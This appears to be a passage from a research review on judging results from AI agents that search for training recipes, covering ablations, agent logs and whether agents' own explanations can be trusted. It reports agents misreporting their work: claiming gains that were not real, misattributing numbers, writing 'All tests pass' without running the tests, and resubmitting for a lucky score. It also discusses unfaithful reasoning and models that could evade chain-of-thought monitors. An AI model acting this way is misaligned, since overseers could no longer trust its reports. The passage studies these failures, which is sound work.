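The first step may already be such a comparison. If the agent changed only the attention and kept the number of tokens the same, speed cannot explain the gain of 0.0077, because the CORE score does not measure training speed. The gain could come from letting every layer attend to the whole text, or from a lucky seed. The change may have helped in two unrelated ways, by improving what the model learns and by freeing time for later changes. The time saving would disappear on a machine where the original layers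 already ran on fast code.

In the image-classification result, part of the time saved came from skipping accuracy checks during training that were used only for logging. Skipping them shortens the run but doesn't make the model learn faster. Another change, a shorter warmup, raised the average accuracy over ten seeds from 95.956% to 96.008%, just enough to pass the 96% threshold. The agent changed nothing else in that comparison, but the gain is only about five more correct answers on 10,000 test images, so it could be luck.

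### A baseline that nobody tuned

An ablation can isolate a change perfectly and still overstate its benefit if the recipe without the change has poor settings. In the NanoChat search, the agents used 200 trials to look for improvements, while the starting recipe had one run and no tuning for the 90-minute limit. A fairer comparison would give people or agents the same number of trials to tune the starting recipe's existing settings.

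Research on optimisers has had this problem for years. Many papers have reported that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that several of these papers had run AdamW at a learning rate taken from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser could therefore seem to double training speed when a better learning rate for AdamW would have done the same.

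They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, adjusting one setting at a time until nothing improved, on models with up to half a billion weights. They extrapolated the settings to larger models. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the best were about 1.1 times as fast. Lion, which Google's program search found, was among a group that averaged less than 1.2 times AdamW's speed. Much of Lion's apparent advantage may therefore need no explanation, at least in this kind of training.

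A comparison of two optimizers can be unfair even when all the other settings are the same. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. The same problem arises in an automated search, because the agent tunes the rest of the recipe around each change it keeps. If it adopts Lion early and then spends a hundred trials adjusting the other settings, swapping AdamW back in at the end will lower the score partly because those settings suit Lion.

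The ordinary ablation measures the effect of a change in one particular recipe. To learn whether the change was needed at all, a team would have to measure

tuned effect of c = best average score with c − best average score without c,

with an equal effort to find the best remaining settings on each side. This is a much bigger job than reverting one line of code, since each side needs its own search. Both measurements are valid, but only the second tests whether something as simple as a new learning rate would have produced the same gain.

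A baseline may also have been measured under different conditions from the winner. The public score for the image recipe was 27.30 seconds, but the same code took 26.36 under the Carnegie Mellon team's timing procedure. If the team had compared its winner with the public score, it would have reported a gain of 7.9% instead of 4.59%. For Parameter Golf, the team used the public score, so the reported 0.81% gain includes any effect of differences between its machines and the ones used for that score.

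### Reading the log or changing one step

Asking a language model to read the log and say what mattered takes much less compute than running ablations. Research on failed agent runs gives some idea of how well this works. In Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, models read the records of failed runs and try to name the step that people had marked as decisive. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best models got about 14% right. The mistake often comes before the step that does the damage. For example, an agent may issue a wrong refund because of a decision it made one step earlier.

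A log shows what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They recommend restoring the agent to an earlier point, changing only the suspected cause, and letting it continue, which is an ablation of the agent's work instead of the recipe.

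*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used such reruns to test how well 13 current models diagnose failures. It collected 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. A model read the full record of a failure and proposed one different action at one step. The software then restored the exact state before that step and let the original agent continue by itself, five times after the new action and five times after the original one. The runs with the original action served as a control, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try even when nothing is changed.

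Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, though the differences among the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Current models can therefore get much more from a log than the 14% suggests, although the two tests measure different things. There may be several working fixes, and a fix can work without addressing the original cause. But even Grok 4.7's fixes failed about half the time, and it took a rerun to find out which ones worked.

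Some studies use a looser standard. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) hold a step responsible if any one of three replacements turns failure into success. They used no placebo, and on three of their four benchmarks a model predicted the result instead of the agent rerunning the remaining steps. By this standard, they found repairs for 42.7% of failures. On the fourth benchmark, which tested programming, their method repaired 41.2%. The agent repaired 80.3% when it criticised and rewrote its whole answer without looking for a responsible step. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends repeated interventions because one successful rerun may be luck.

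A rerun also has to change only the setting being tested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of 24 simulated tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the tasks when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored it, every copy matched the original. A team that restarts training from a checkpoint can make the same mistake and change the order of the remaining data along with the setting it meant to test.

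Rerunning an agent from the NanoChat search could test whether a result about faster attention prompted it to propose more tokens, which ablating the recipe cannot do. Someone could restore the record the agent saw just before the proposal, delete that result, and check how often the agent still proposes more tokens. Only training runs can show whether the extra tokens raised the score.

### From the part to the mechanism

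A team that has done all this knows which change raised the score against a well-tuned baseline, but not how that change worked. To find out, the team would naturally look for a property that differs between the better and worse versions and correlates with the score. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong even with careful statistics.

Their audit, published in August, concerns programs that design RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical base that folds up as the bases pair. Given a target shape, a program searches for a sequence that folds into it, checking its attempts with prediction software. The researchers compared their own program with two written by language models. All three used the same two predictors during the search, and the researchers then tested the designs with a third predictor that none of the programs had used.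 On cases where both sides had passed the first two predictors, 29.3% of the designs from the language models' programs also passed the third, compared with 9.5% of those from the researchers' program.

Ablations of the researchers' program showed that its success depended mostly on the loop that repeatedly altered a sequence and checked it again. Without the loop, the program solved 1 target out of 60 instead of 37, according to the predictors it used in its search. Removing the goal that guided the search reduced the 37 to about 29 by the same measure, but the number confirmed by all three predictors stayed at 4. These ablations did not explain why the agents' programs did better.

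The researchers looked for the reason and reached four plausible conclusions that turned out to be wrong:

- The agents' designs contained fewer stretches that could pair in the wrong place, and among the researchers' own designs, those with fewer such stretches were confirmed more often. The researchers altered their program to avoid them. The stretches became rarer, but the confirmation rate went from 10.8% to 9.0%.
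- The agents' designs were more strongly committed to a single fold. When the researchers moved their own designs 60% of the way towards the agents' level, the paired comparison showed no change at all.
- Six properties at first seemed to distinguish the two sets of designs. The researchers had included a control that should have shown no difference once they accounted for the mix of bases. It still showed one, which meant that their test was picking up the mix of bases instead.
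- The agents' code asked for many more search steps, which suggested that it won by searching harder. Counting the actual calls to the main predictor showed that it made between a fifth and a tenth as many.

The first two correlations had strong statistical support, but Chen and colleagues treated each correlation as only a possible cause and tried to transplant the property into the weaker program. They first checked that the transplant had worked. One early attempt left the number of wrongly pairing stretches unchanged, so they discarded it as a bug instead of counting it as evidence against the idea. They had also decided to accept a possible cause only if the confirmation rate rose without the program solving fewer targets by its own standard.

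They tested seven candidates this way, and none closed the gap, so they still don't know why the agents' programs are better. The study also has limitations. The researchers chose the two agent-written programs from six because the others kept running out of time, and they have no dated record to prove that they fixed their rules in advance. A failed transplant also doesn't completely rule out a property, since the property might help only when combined with something else in the agents' code.

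The method would work for training recipes as well. In the arithmetic example, the team might suspect that warmup helps by preventing very large early updates. It could measure those updates, limit them some other way in a recipe without warmup, confirm that they had shrunk, and see whether the 2 points came back. Clipping is another way to limit them. It gains the same 2 points alone and adds nothing when warmup is already there, as one would expect if both worked by preventing large updates. The overlap that made each change look useless when the team removed it is therefore good evidence about the mechanism.

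## What a research log preserves and what it loses

Before running ablations, which need new training runs, a team can look at what the search has already recorded. They can use that record to settle some questions about a winning recipe, but even a complete record will leave others open if the agents never ran the experiments needed to answer them.

### What a full log contains

Many agents decide what to write down, and according to Ding and colleagues, they rarely complete and check their records unprompted. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes most of this choice for agents that do post-training. It was built at ByteDance and three universities.

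When an agent asks Athanor to train or test a model, it writes the request to a journal before starting the work, so even a job that crashes is recorded. For every checkpoint, it stores the version of the code, the datasets used and the earlier checkpoints that went into it. It also keeps every answer the model gave in a test, the agents' notes, and full transcripts of their sessions.

| Part of the log | What it can help people find out |
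|---|---|
| Requests, with times | What the agents tried, in what order, and what they could have known by then |
| Versions of the code and data | Exactly how two recipes differed |
| Scores | Why the loop kept a change |
| Individual answers | What the model did differently after a change, including any trick that fooled the grader |
| Lineage | Which earlier recipes and checkpoints the winner came from |
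| Notes and transcripts | The reason the agent gave for trying a change, and what it had read beforehand |

It also matters when the agent wrote its reason down. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a project in which the agent has to store its plans before running the experiments that use them. It can add to the records but not alter them, and it marks whether each claim is exploratory. If the agent in the arithmetic example wrote "long solutions contain more mistakes" before the trial, the result could have counted against the idea, whereas an agent writing this afterwards may have picked the idea to fit the result.

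### Four agents and 104 hours

Zhou and colleagues tested Athanor with four agents running Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs. The agents started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw text predictor from Alibaba. Their goal was to raise its average score on six tasks: mathematics, logic puzzles, programming, general knowledge, following instructions, and household errands in a text game. They could use public data but no other language model, and nobody gave them research advice. In 104 hours they ran 500 jobs and requested 255 full evaluations, at a total cost of about $11,800.

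Afterwards the researchers scored the team's final model on a held-out suite, which tests the same six abilities with different questions. The agents did not know the suite existed. The researchers compared the model with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Alibaba's own post-trained model of the same size.

| Model | Development, original limits | Held-out, original limits | Development, longer answers | Held-out, longer answers |
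|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.1 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Starter code, unchanged | 36.4 | 20.4 | not tested | not tested |
| The agents' model | 66.1 | 46.7 | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's model | 66.4 | 48.0 | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The researchers added the measurement with longer answers after the campaign because models that reason at length had been running out of space. The difference between the agents' model and Alibaba's is within the uncertainty under both sets of limits. But on the held-out suite with the original limits, the agents' model led by 78.8 to 65.9 on household errands and trailed by 63.7 to 81.0 on logic. Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size did much better than either, with a held-out score of 63.0 when it could write longer answers.

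The final model descends from models trained by all four agents. They fine-tuned the base model on worked solutions, continued with reinforcement learning, merged several models by averaging their weights, and trained the merged models on their own shortest correct answers. The best ancestor at each stage scored 49.7 after fine-tuning, 61.7 after reinforcement learning, 65.5 after merging and 66.1 at the end. The differences between these scores do not measure what each stage contributed, because the best ancestors came from different agents. Agent 3 trained the model that scored 49.7, while Agent 4 trained the one that scored 61.7 and its own fine-tuned model had scored 48.0.

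Timestamps in the journal can suggest a cause or rule one out. For almost 16 hours, no agent used a teammate's checkpoint. The campaign's operator then told the agents that the result would count for the whole team, and 56 seconds later one of them fetched a teammate's checkpoint. The message almost certainly prompted the sharing. From hour 21, every new best score came from a model that combined several agents' training, but nobody ran a campaign without sharing, so it isn't clear how much sharing helped. At hour 97, the operator sent the agents statistics on how many of their models' answers hit the length limit. They had already submitted all four final models, so the statistics cannot explain the result.

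### Finding the repetition loops

The log is most useful for explaining what happened to Agent 3's first fine-tuned model, which scored 49.7. Many of its answers ran to the length limit and received no credit. The agent examined them and found that many were loops, repeating the same text until they reached the limit. Loops accounted for 331 of the 351 overlong answers in programming and 238 of the 292 in logic, but only 46 of the 486 in mathematics.

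The difference between tasks was a clue. In the mathematics test, the evaluator drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the other tests, it always took the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, which can easily leave a model repeating the same text.

Agent 3 first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the better ones more likely. After 25 steps, the greedy answers looped as often as before. The model had written its training answers by random sampling, which rarely produces loops, so training had few loops to discourage. The agent then rewrote the program to make about a quarter of the training answers greedy. A looping answer scored zero, and training made it less likely whenever another answer to the same problem did better. After 20 steps, the number of loops in a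 small set of test answers had fallen from 86 to 18. After 40 steps, the model scored 57.3 on the full development suite.

The log contains the overlong answers, the agent's count of the loops, the failed first attempt, the new code with a comment explaining it, and the scores before and after. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a record of scores alone would not have shown the cause.

Even this log does not show how much of the 7.6-point gain came from the greedy answers. When Agent 3 restarted the training, it also rebuilt the set of problems, for example by keeping only the smaller logic puzzles. Some of the gain may also have come from reinforcement learning itself. The fall in loops is easier to attribute to the greedy answers, because the earlier run without them had not reduced loops. To measure the effect on the score, someone would have to train on the rebuilt problems without greedy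 answers. Agent 1 later adopted the change and its model's score rose from 52.2 to 56.5, but that model had also trained for 25 more steps.

### A data source that nobody compared

The log is much less help with the most important choice of data. Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same main source for fine-tuning, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of long worked solutions from a stronger model. It supplied 76% to 87% of the public examples in each agent's first mixture. Of the 447 datasets available, the agents looked at 43 and used 27. They never trained two models that differed only in the source of their data, so the log can't show whether this choice mattered. Their agreement is weak evidence for it, since all four were copies of the same model.

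At hour 36, Agent 3 noticed that every model on the team depended on this collection, and started a new line of models on other data. Ten hours later the new line was stuck at about 55, while the team's best was about 62, so the agent dropped it. The comparison was unequal because the team's best model already combined the work of several agents.

A fair test would have repeated Agent 1's first fine-tuning with another source in place of the shared one. The original run took 51 GPU-hours, so repeating it would have taken about 1.5% of the campaign's GPU time, or about $180 at the prices the researchers use. Detecting a small difference would also have required repeat runs.

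The agents also rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct. Each displayed 30 to 70 excerpts in the first six hours, and they removed material with the wrong format or length. One agent noted that some answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. The log contains the plan but no result showing whether those answers did any harm.

Where the log contains a comparison, a single score for each model may mislead. From the second day, the agents retested 23 of their best checkpoints on new seeds. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, as expected from the winner's curse. The first scores were too high by only 0.4 points on average and 1.1 at most, but some choices depended on differences of that size. Agent 3, for example, tried moving a merged model's weights further from those of the base model. A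 move of 20% scored 64.6 in its first test, against 64.0 for a move of 10%, and the agent chose 20%. After three more tests, the average for 20% was also 64.0. In this campaign a new seed repeats only the test, so these figures don't show how much the score would vary if someone trained the model again.

### Runs that did not happen as recorded

A log can also be wrong about what ran. A developer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly left an agent running a version of Karpathy's autoresearch overnight on a rented GPU. The agent ran 40 experiments, kept nine changes and improved the loss by 5.9%. When progress stopped, the developer started reading the logs.

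The cause was a linter, a tool that checks and tidies code. Each time the agent saved the training file, the linter changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 before the run began. The agent didn't notice because it checked the recorded versions of the file, not the one the machine ran.

From some point on, the log therefore recorded the learning rate the agent had chosen, while the scores came from runs that used a different one. Anyone who copied a recorded recipe to a machine without the linter would train with a learning rate of 0.5 and might get a different result. If the agent compared a recipe from before the interference with one from after it, they would differ in learning rate as well as in the intended change. The developer lost about four hours of computing and found the problem only because the scores had stopped improving.

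The developer plans to check the file before every future experiment. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, built similar checks into a search for better training data. Its system rejects a run if the code contains changes that the agent has not recorded. It also copies the exact list of training examples and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the list does. The training program computes the fingerprint again before the first step and does not start if the two differ.

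When a repeat run gives a different result, people can compare the records of both runs to find where they diverged. Ding and colleagues describe a method for this that Missier and colleagues published in 2014. This method would not reveal the linter if both records contained only the version of the file that the agent had saved.

Checks like these cannot recover a missing file. During the Athanor campaign, the computing platform reclaimed three of the four machines, and any large files stored only on their local disks were lost. The researchers later tried to search the 108 datasets behind the final model for leaked test questions, but 30 no longer existed and 17 were too large or took too long to search. They found no leaks in the other 61. They also rebuilt two agents' fine-tuning mixtures from the recipe and found no leaks in those.

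### The diary of a data-mixture search

The Hugging Face search shows what a diary can add to a table of scores. An agent running Claude Opus 5 trained 19 models to answer questions about images. It used the same training code and tests throughout but gave each model a different mixture of data. An experiment took about 38 hours, so the system started a new session of the agent whenever a job finished or failed. Each session relied on what earlier ones had written down. One file held the facts of every experiment, including its recipe, parent experiment and scores. In another, the logbook, the agent kept a diary of what it had tried, how it interpreted the results and what it planned to do next.

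Experiment 5 had the best mixture by Hugging Face's average of ten benchmarks, scoring 62.8% compared with 58.8% for a mixture that people had built. The agent's own average ranked experiment 11 first. Nobody had told the agent how to combine the scores, and the diary shows that it changed its method several times. It had a good reason to average several checkpoints, because on ScienceQA, a test of school science, scores from successive checkpoints of the same run varied about five times as much as the choice of questions could explain.

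The diary also shows where part of experiment 11's recipe came from. For three days the agent didn't understand why models often got no marks on ScienceQA when they gave the right letter and added an explanation. It tried to correct this through the training data, and in one experiment it showed the model mostly long answers first and mostly short ones later. Then it read the grading program and found that the program accepted an explanation on the same line as the letter but rejected one that followed a blank line. After Hugging Face fixed this, experiment 5's ScienceQA score went from 4.6 points below the baseline to 1.6 above it.

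Experiment 11 had kept the order of long answers before short ones, an idea the agent first tried because of a faulty grader. The recipe still ranked first by the agent's average after the correction. The ordering may help for some other reason or do nothing, and finding out would take an ablation.

The agent also recorded why it didn't run one experiment. Hugging Face had expected it to create a lot of new training data by having another model write questions about images. The agent calculated that a day's work on eight GPUs would cover about 57,000 images, or 0.6% of the examples in a typical list. Hugging Face thinks the decision was short-sighted and suggests that two million new examples might have made a difference. At the agent's estimated rate, creating them would take 35 days on eight GPUs. Readers can check this arithmetic in the diary, but they can't tell how well the new data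 would have worked.

### Comparisons that never took place

No log can contain a comparison the agents never ran. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes the related point that the standard formats for tracing how a system produced a result show what the system ran, but not why a research claim is correct.

In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) show how often finished experiments fail to support a claim. They work at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company where agents test changes to recommendation models. Their system drew 14 candidate claims from completed experiments, approved nine and withheld five, for reasons that included too little evidence and experiments that mixed several possible causes. One approved claim was that a normalisation step kept a model stable. An ablation supported it, since removing the step cut the average score from 0.65 to 0.54 on a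 scale where guessing gives 0.5. In a withheld case, the agent had made some initial weights smaller, which neither fixed the problem nor noticeably changed the score. A language model did much of the checking, so some of these decisions may be wrong.

Agents make some of the necessary comparisons without being asked. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent spent ten weeks designing an image-recognition model on its own. It tested about a hundred changes, wrote down its motive before each one, and almost always proposed an ablation after a success. But it never proposed measuring how much results varied between random seeds, although its instructions listed this as a possible direction. Its log shows which part the agent credited with a gain, but often not whether the gain was larger than the noise.

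Some of the agent's findings also stopped being true when conditions changed. Drop path randomly skips parts of a network during training. Removing it raised accuracy by 0.46 points on a small dataset, but lowered accuracy by 0.60 points with a larger model and a harder dataset. A log entry therefore needs to include the test conditions as well as the result.

A complete log lets people distinguish ideas that failed from ideas that nobody tried. Zhou and colleagues needed a record of every job to establish that the comparison of data sources was missing.

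### Too much to read

Even when the relevant run took place, people may struggle to find it. The Athanor agents made 8,243 calls to their language model, and reviewing each for a minute would take 137 hours, longer than the campaign. The lineage narrows the search, since only 22 of the 174 evaluated checkpoints are ancestors of the final model. But a reader who follows only the lineage will miss the failures, such as Agent 3's attempt to use other data.

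A log's writing can also be hard to understand. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, in which four to six Claude agents produce a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours. The agents' language becomes harder to follow as a run goes on. One late submission's title included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". A reader would have to go back through earlier submissions to understand this.

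Researchers can have another language model read the log, but the Arcadia team suspects that people ask it to look for what they already expect to find. In one run, an agent sent in more than ten near-identical submissions to try for a lucky score, yet a researcher reported afterward that all the agents had done valuable work.

A commenter on the Arcadia post suggested that agents submit written instructions, which a separate agent would have to turn into a working solution. Instructions clear enough for that would probably be clear to people too. They would make it easier to understand what the recipe was, but they wouldn't need to include an explanation of why it worked.

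## Whether the agent's own explanation can be trusted

Agents usually give their own explanation, in notes during the search or in a summary at the end. Suppose the agent in the arithmetic example writes that it removed the worked solutions longer than 300 words because long solutions contain more mistakes. It adds that the score rose from 300 to 318 because the model no longer learned from those mistakes.

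The log shows the removal and both scores, so the agent accurately described what it ran. But it may have got the idea from a teammate's note that short solutions had scored well, and would have made the same change without considering mistakes. In that case, the stated reason wasn't its actual reason for the change. If the score rose only because the model now puts its answer on the last line, the agent is also wrong about what caused the improvement. Someone who checked the numbers and found them correct might easily trust both explanations.

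An explanation therefore has to meet three separate standards, and each needs different evidence.

| Standard | What it requires | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | The agent ran what it describes and got those results | The log |
| Faithful reason | The stated reason moved the agent | Rerunning the agent with the suspected reason added or removed |
| True cause | The stated cause raised the score | Further training runs |

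An agent can also meet the second standard and fail the third. If it acted on the idea about mistakes, its reason was faithful even if the idea was wrong.

### What agents report and what they ran

Checking a report by hand means finding the action behind every statement. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work by turning an agent's log into a network that links what the agent stated to what it did.

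A language model reads the log five steps at a time. It writes a card for each action, such as a test or a code change, and for each statement, such as a belief or a prediction. Every card must quote the log, and a program discards any card whose quotation doesn't appear there. The model then answers narrow questions, such as whether a test bears on a prediction. It answers each question three times, and the majority decides. Finally, a program assembles the network and does the counting.

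A statement stays untested until an action returns a result that supports or contradicts it, so confident wording doesn't count as evidence. For example, "Long solutions contain more mistakes" would stay untested until the agent ran a relevant check, such as counting the errors in fifty long solutions. The language model might still accept the higher score as support, even though other causes could explain it equally well. Shi and colleagues partly guard against this by marking an agent down when it adds a cause that its results did not show.

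Most of the scores are the share of opportunities that the agent took. In one run, for example, the agent launched 62 experiments. For 30 of them, it read the result, said what it meant, and did not later withdraw it as a bug or a misreading. The method doesn't use a correct answer or the final score, so it also works on research where nobody knows the answer.

Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. In 91 runs, agents had ten hours on one GPU to post-train a small language model. In 20 they designed chips, and in 8 they tried to speed up the training of a small GPT model. Scoring the same log twice gave scores that differed by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The part of the method that checks for cheating flagged 10 of the 11 post-training runs that the benchmark's auditors had judged to involve cheating.

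#### Gains that were not real

For the chip designs and the GPT speed task, the researchers could compare the agents' claims with the logged results of 460 experiments. They counted an improvement as real if it beat the best result so far in that run.

| How the agent read the result | GPT speed: real improvement | Chips: real improvement | GPT speed: agent built on it | Chips: agent built on it |
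|---|---|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No stated reading | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. On the chip tasks the claims were uninformative, since the experiments that agents called improvements did no better than the ones they didn't comment on. The claims were informative on the speed task, but agents made them several times too often. Rerunning an unchanged recipe on that task shifted the loss more than most changes to the recipe did.

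The agents then relied on these readings. On the speed task, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a gain that was not real. The test is strict, because an agent that wrote "improved" may have meant only that a change beat the version before it. The figures also leave out the 91 post-training runs, which are the closest to a search for recipes.

The logs also show when agents wrote down their ideas. GPT-5.5 stated 43% of its ideas before the first experiment that tested them, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 did so for only 2% and 3%. The agents could have fitted the other ideas to the results. But some models' logs omit their reasoning, and Shi and colleagues cannot tell whether an agent reasoned without writing it down or did not reason at all.

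#### Real numbers from the wrong run

An agent's report can misreport a real number as well as invent one. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers that agents had written on open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Only 21 had passed a language model's integrity check. The researchers traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

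In the arithmetic example, the agent might give 318 as the average of five seeds when it was the best result of the five. Searching the files for "318" wouldn't catch the error, because the number does appear there. In the study, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also tests whether the words around a number point to one result. Human checkers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were traceable too, so failing the check is poor evidence that a number is wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

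Mismatches of this sort are common in research by agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 100 tasks based on published science. A judging agent then checked the code, data and logs of all 800 runs. In 77.5% of runs it found a conclusion that the method did not support, and in 60.5% it found a claim it could not trace to anything the agent had run. The share of runs with invented results varied much more between systems, from 3 in 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7-max. Better models may therefore invent fewer results without matching their claims to their files any more carefully.

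#### Reports that drift back to the plan

Even an accurate report omits most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The sessions involved everyday programming rather than research. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

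A summary has to leave things out. It is more worrying that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more the steps in its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done (a correlation of 0.55). Agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average. The measurement is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contain very few claims. But if research agents do the same, a summary could present a series of sensible hypotheses when the actual search was less orderly.

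In some reports, the agent claimed results it had never checked. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any of them. The researchers can't say how common this is. They had asked a language model to judge which claims the log supported, but it was too lenient. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a human coder accepted 36%, so they drew no conclusions from its judgments.

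### Whether the stated reason moved the agent

An agent's log can't show whether the agent's stated reason is faithful, because that reason is part of the log. Researchers test faithfulness by supplying a reason themselves. They ask a model each question with and without a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model gives that answer much more often with the cue, the cue influenced it. They then check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue's influence.

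In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a cue can be a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, or a piece of grading code that reveals C as the correct answer. A judging model then looks for any reference to the professor or the code in what the tested model wrote.

Most of these tests examine the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two models that are now old. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

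#### Cues that arrive through a tool

A research agent gets most of its information through tools, including scores, files and other agents' notes. It may be less open about this information than about what a person tells it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August on 15 open-weight models, including very large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

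Their cues revealed a user's preference on a question of politics, ethics or style. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some cues stated the preference outright, while others were raw emails or browsing histories from which the model had to infer it. The researchers also required the chain of thought to record a decision to fit the answer to the preference, which is a stricter standard than a mere mention.

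All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the cue came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the two channels ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

These models were adapting to a user's opinions, which is fairly different from choosing a training experiment. A team could adapt the test to a recipe search by rerunning the agent from just before a proposal and, in half of the reruns, adding a note from a teammate that short solutions had scored well. If agents with the note proposed removing long solutions much more often but still cited only mistakes as their reason, that explanation would be incomplete at best.

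#### Reasoning that monitors can no longer follow

A cue test detects only one way a chain of thought can mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes this as rationalisation, where a model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification. Sometimes a model needs to write text to think, but the words don't reflect the computation. Researchers look for this by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A model could also hide information in its exact choice of words, in which case its performance should drop when someone rewords the text without changing the apparent meaning.

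Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes test results for all these failures. The published results are mixed. Anthropic's automated audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which Davies and Bearman quote, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning, and it is better at controlling what it writes.

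OpenAI says models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Its evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade them, and it has seen no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. An agent searching for training recipes usually has no reason to hide its thinking, but people may still learn less from reading its chain of thought than they did from reading those of earlier models.

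#### Explanations that help people predict

Cue tests look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured how much explanations help. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar question, such as one about an older patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is

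gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors and the gain is 0.25. The 18 models had gains from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have information about their own decisions that an outsider cannot work out from the answer.

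But about 6% to 9% of the larger models' explanations misled all five predictors. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it would avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

#### What would show that an explanation draws on the real cause

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without drawing on whatever produced them. The model might notice a pattern in its own answers, as an outsider would, and describe that. An explanation that omits a cue leaves a similar doubt, because the cue may still have shaped the explanation. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) sets out what evidence would settle the matter and applies that standard to four small models.

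The four models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three of them, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain why they chose it. Three of the four gave the expert's view as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the other in 6.4%.

Eftekharizadeh altered the models' internal activity to test whether the cue still affected their explanations. If a model uses a stored representation of the cue when it explains itself, changing that representation should change the explanation in a predictable direction. But almost any disturbance inside a model changes what it writes, so the effect counts as evidence only if it is larger than that of a similar disturbance that contains no information about the cue.

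This test weakened one result that had looked convincing. Eftekharizadeh found a pattern of activity that identified the cue very accurately, and altering it had a much larger effect than altering a random pattern. He then repeated the procedure with the cue labels scrambled, so that the new pattern could not represent the cue. Altering the new pattern still produced 61% to 76% of the effect of altering the original one. The fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the alterations compared were not equally large.

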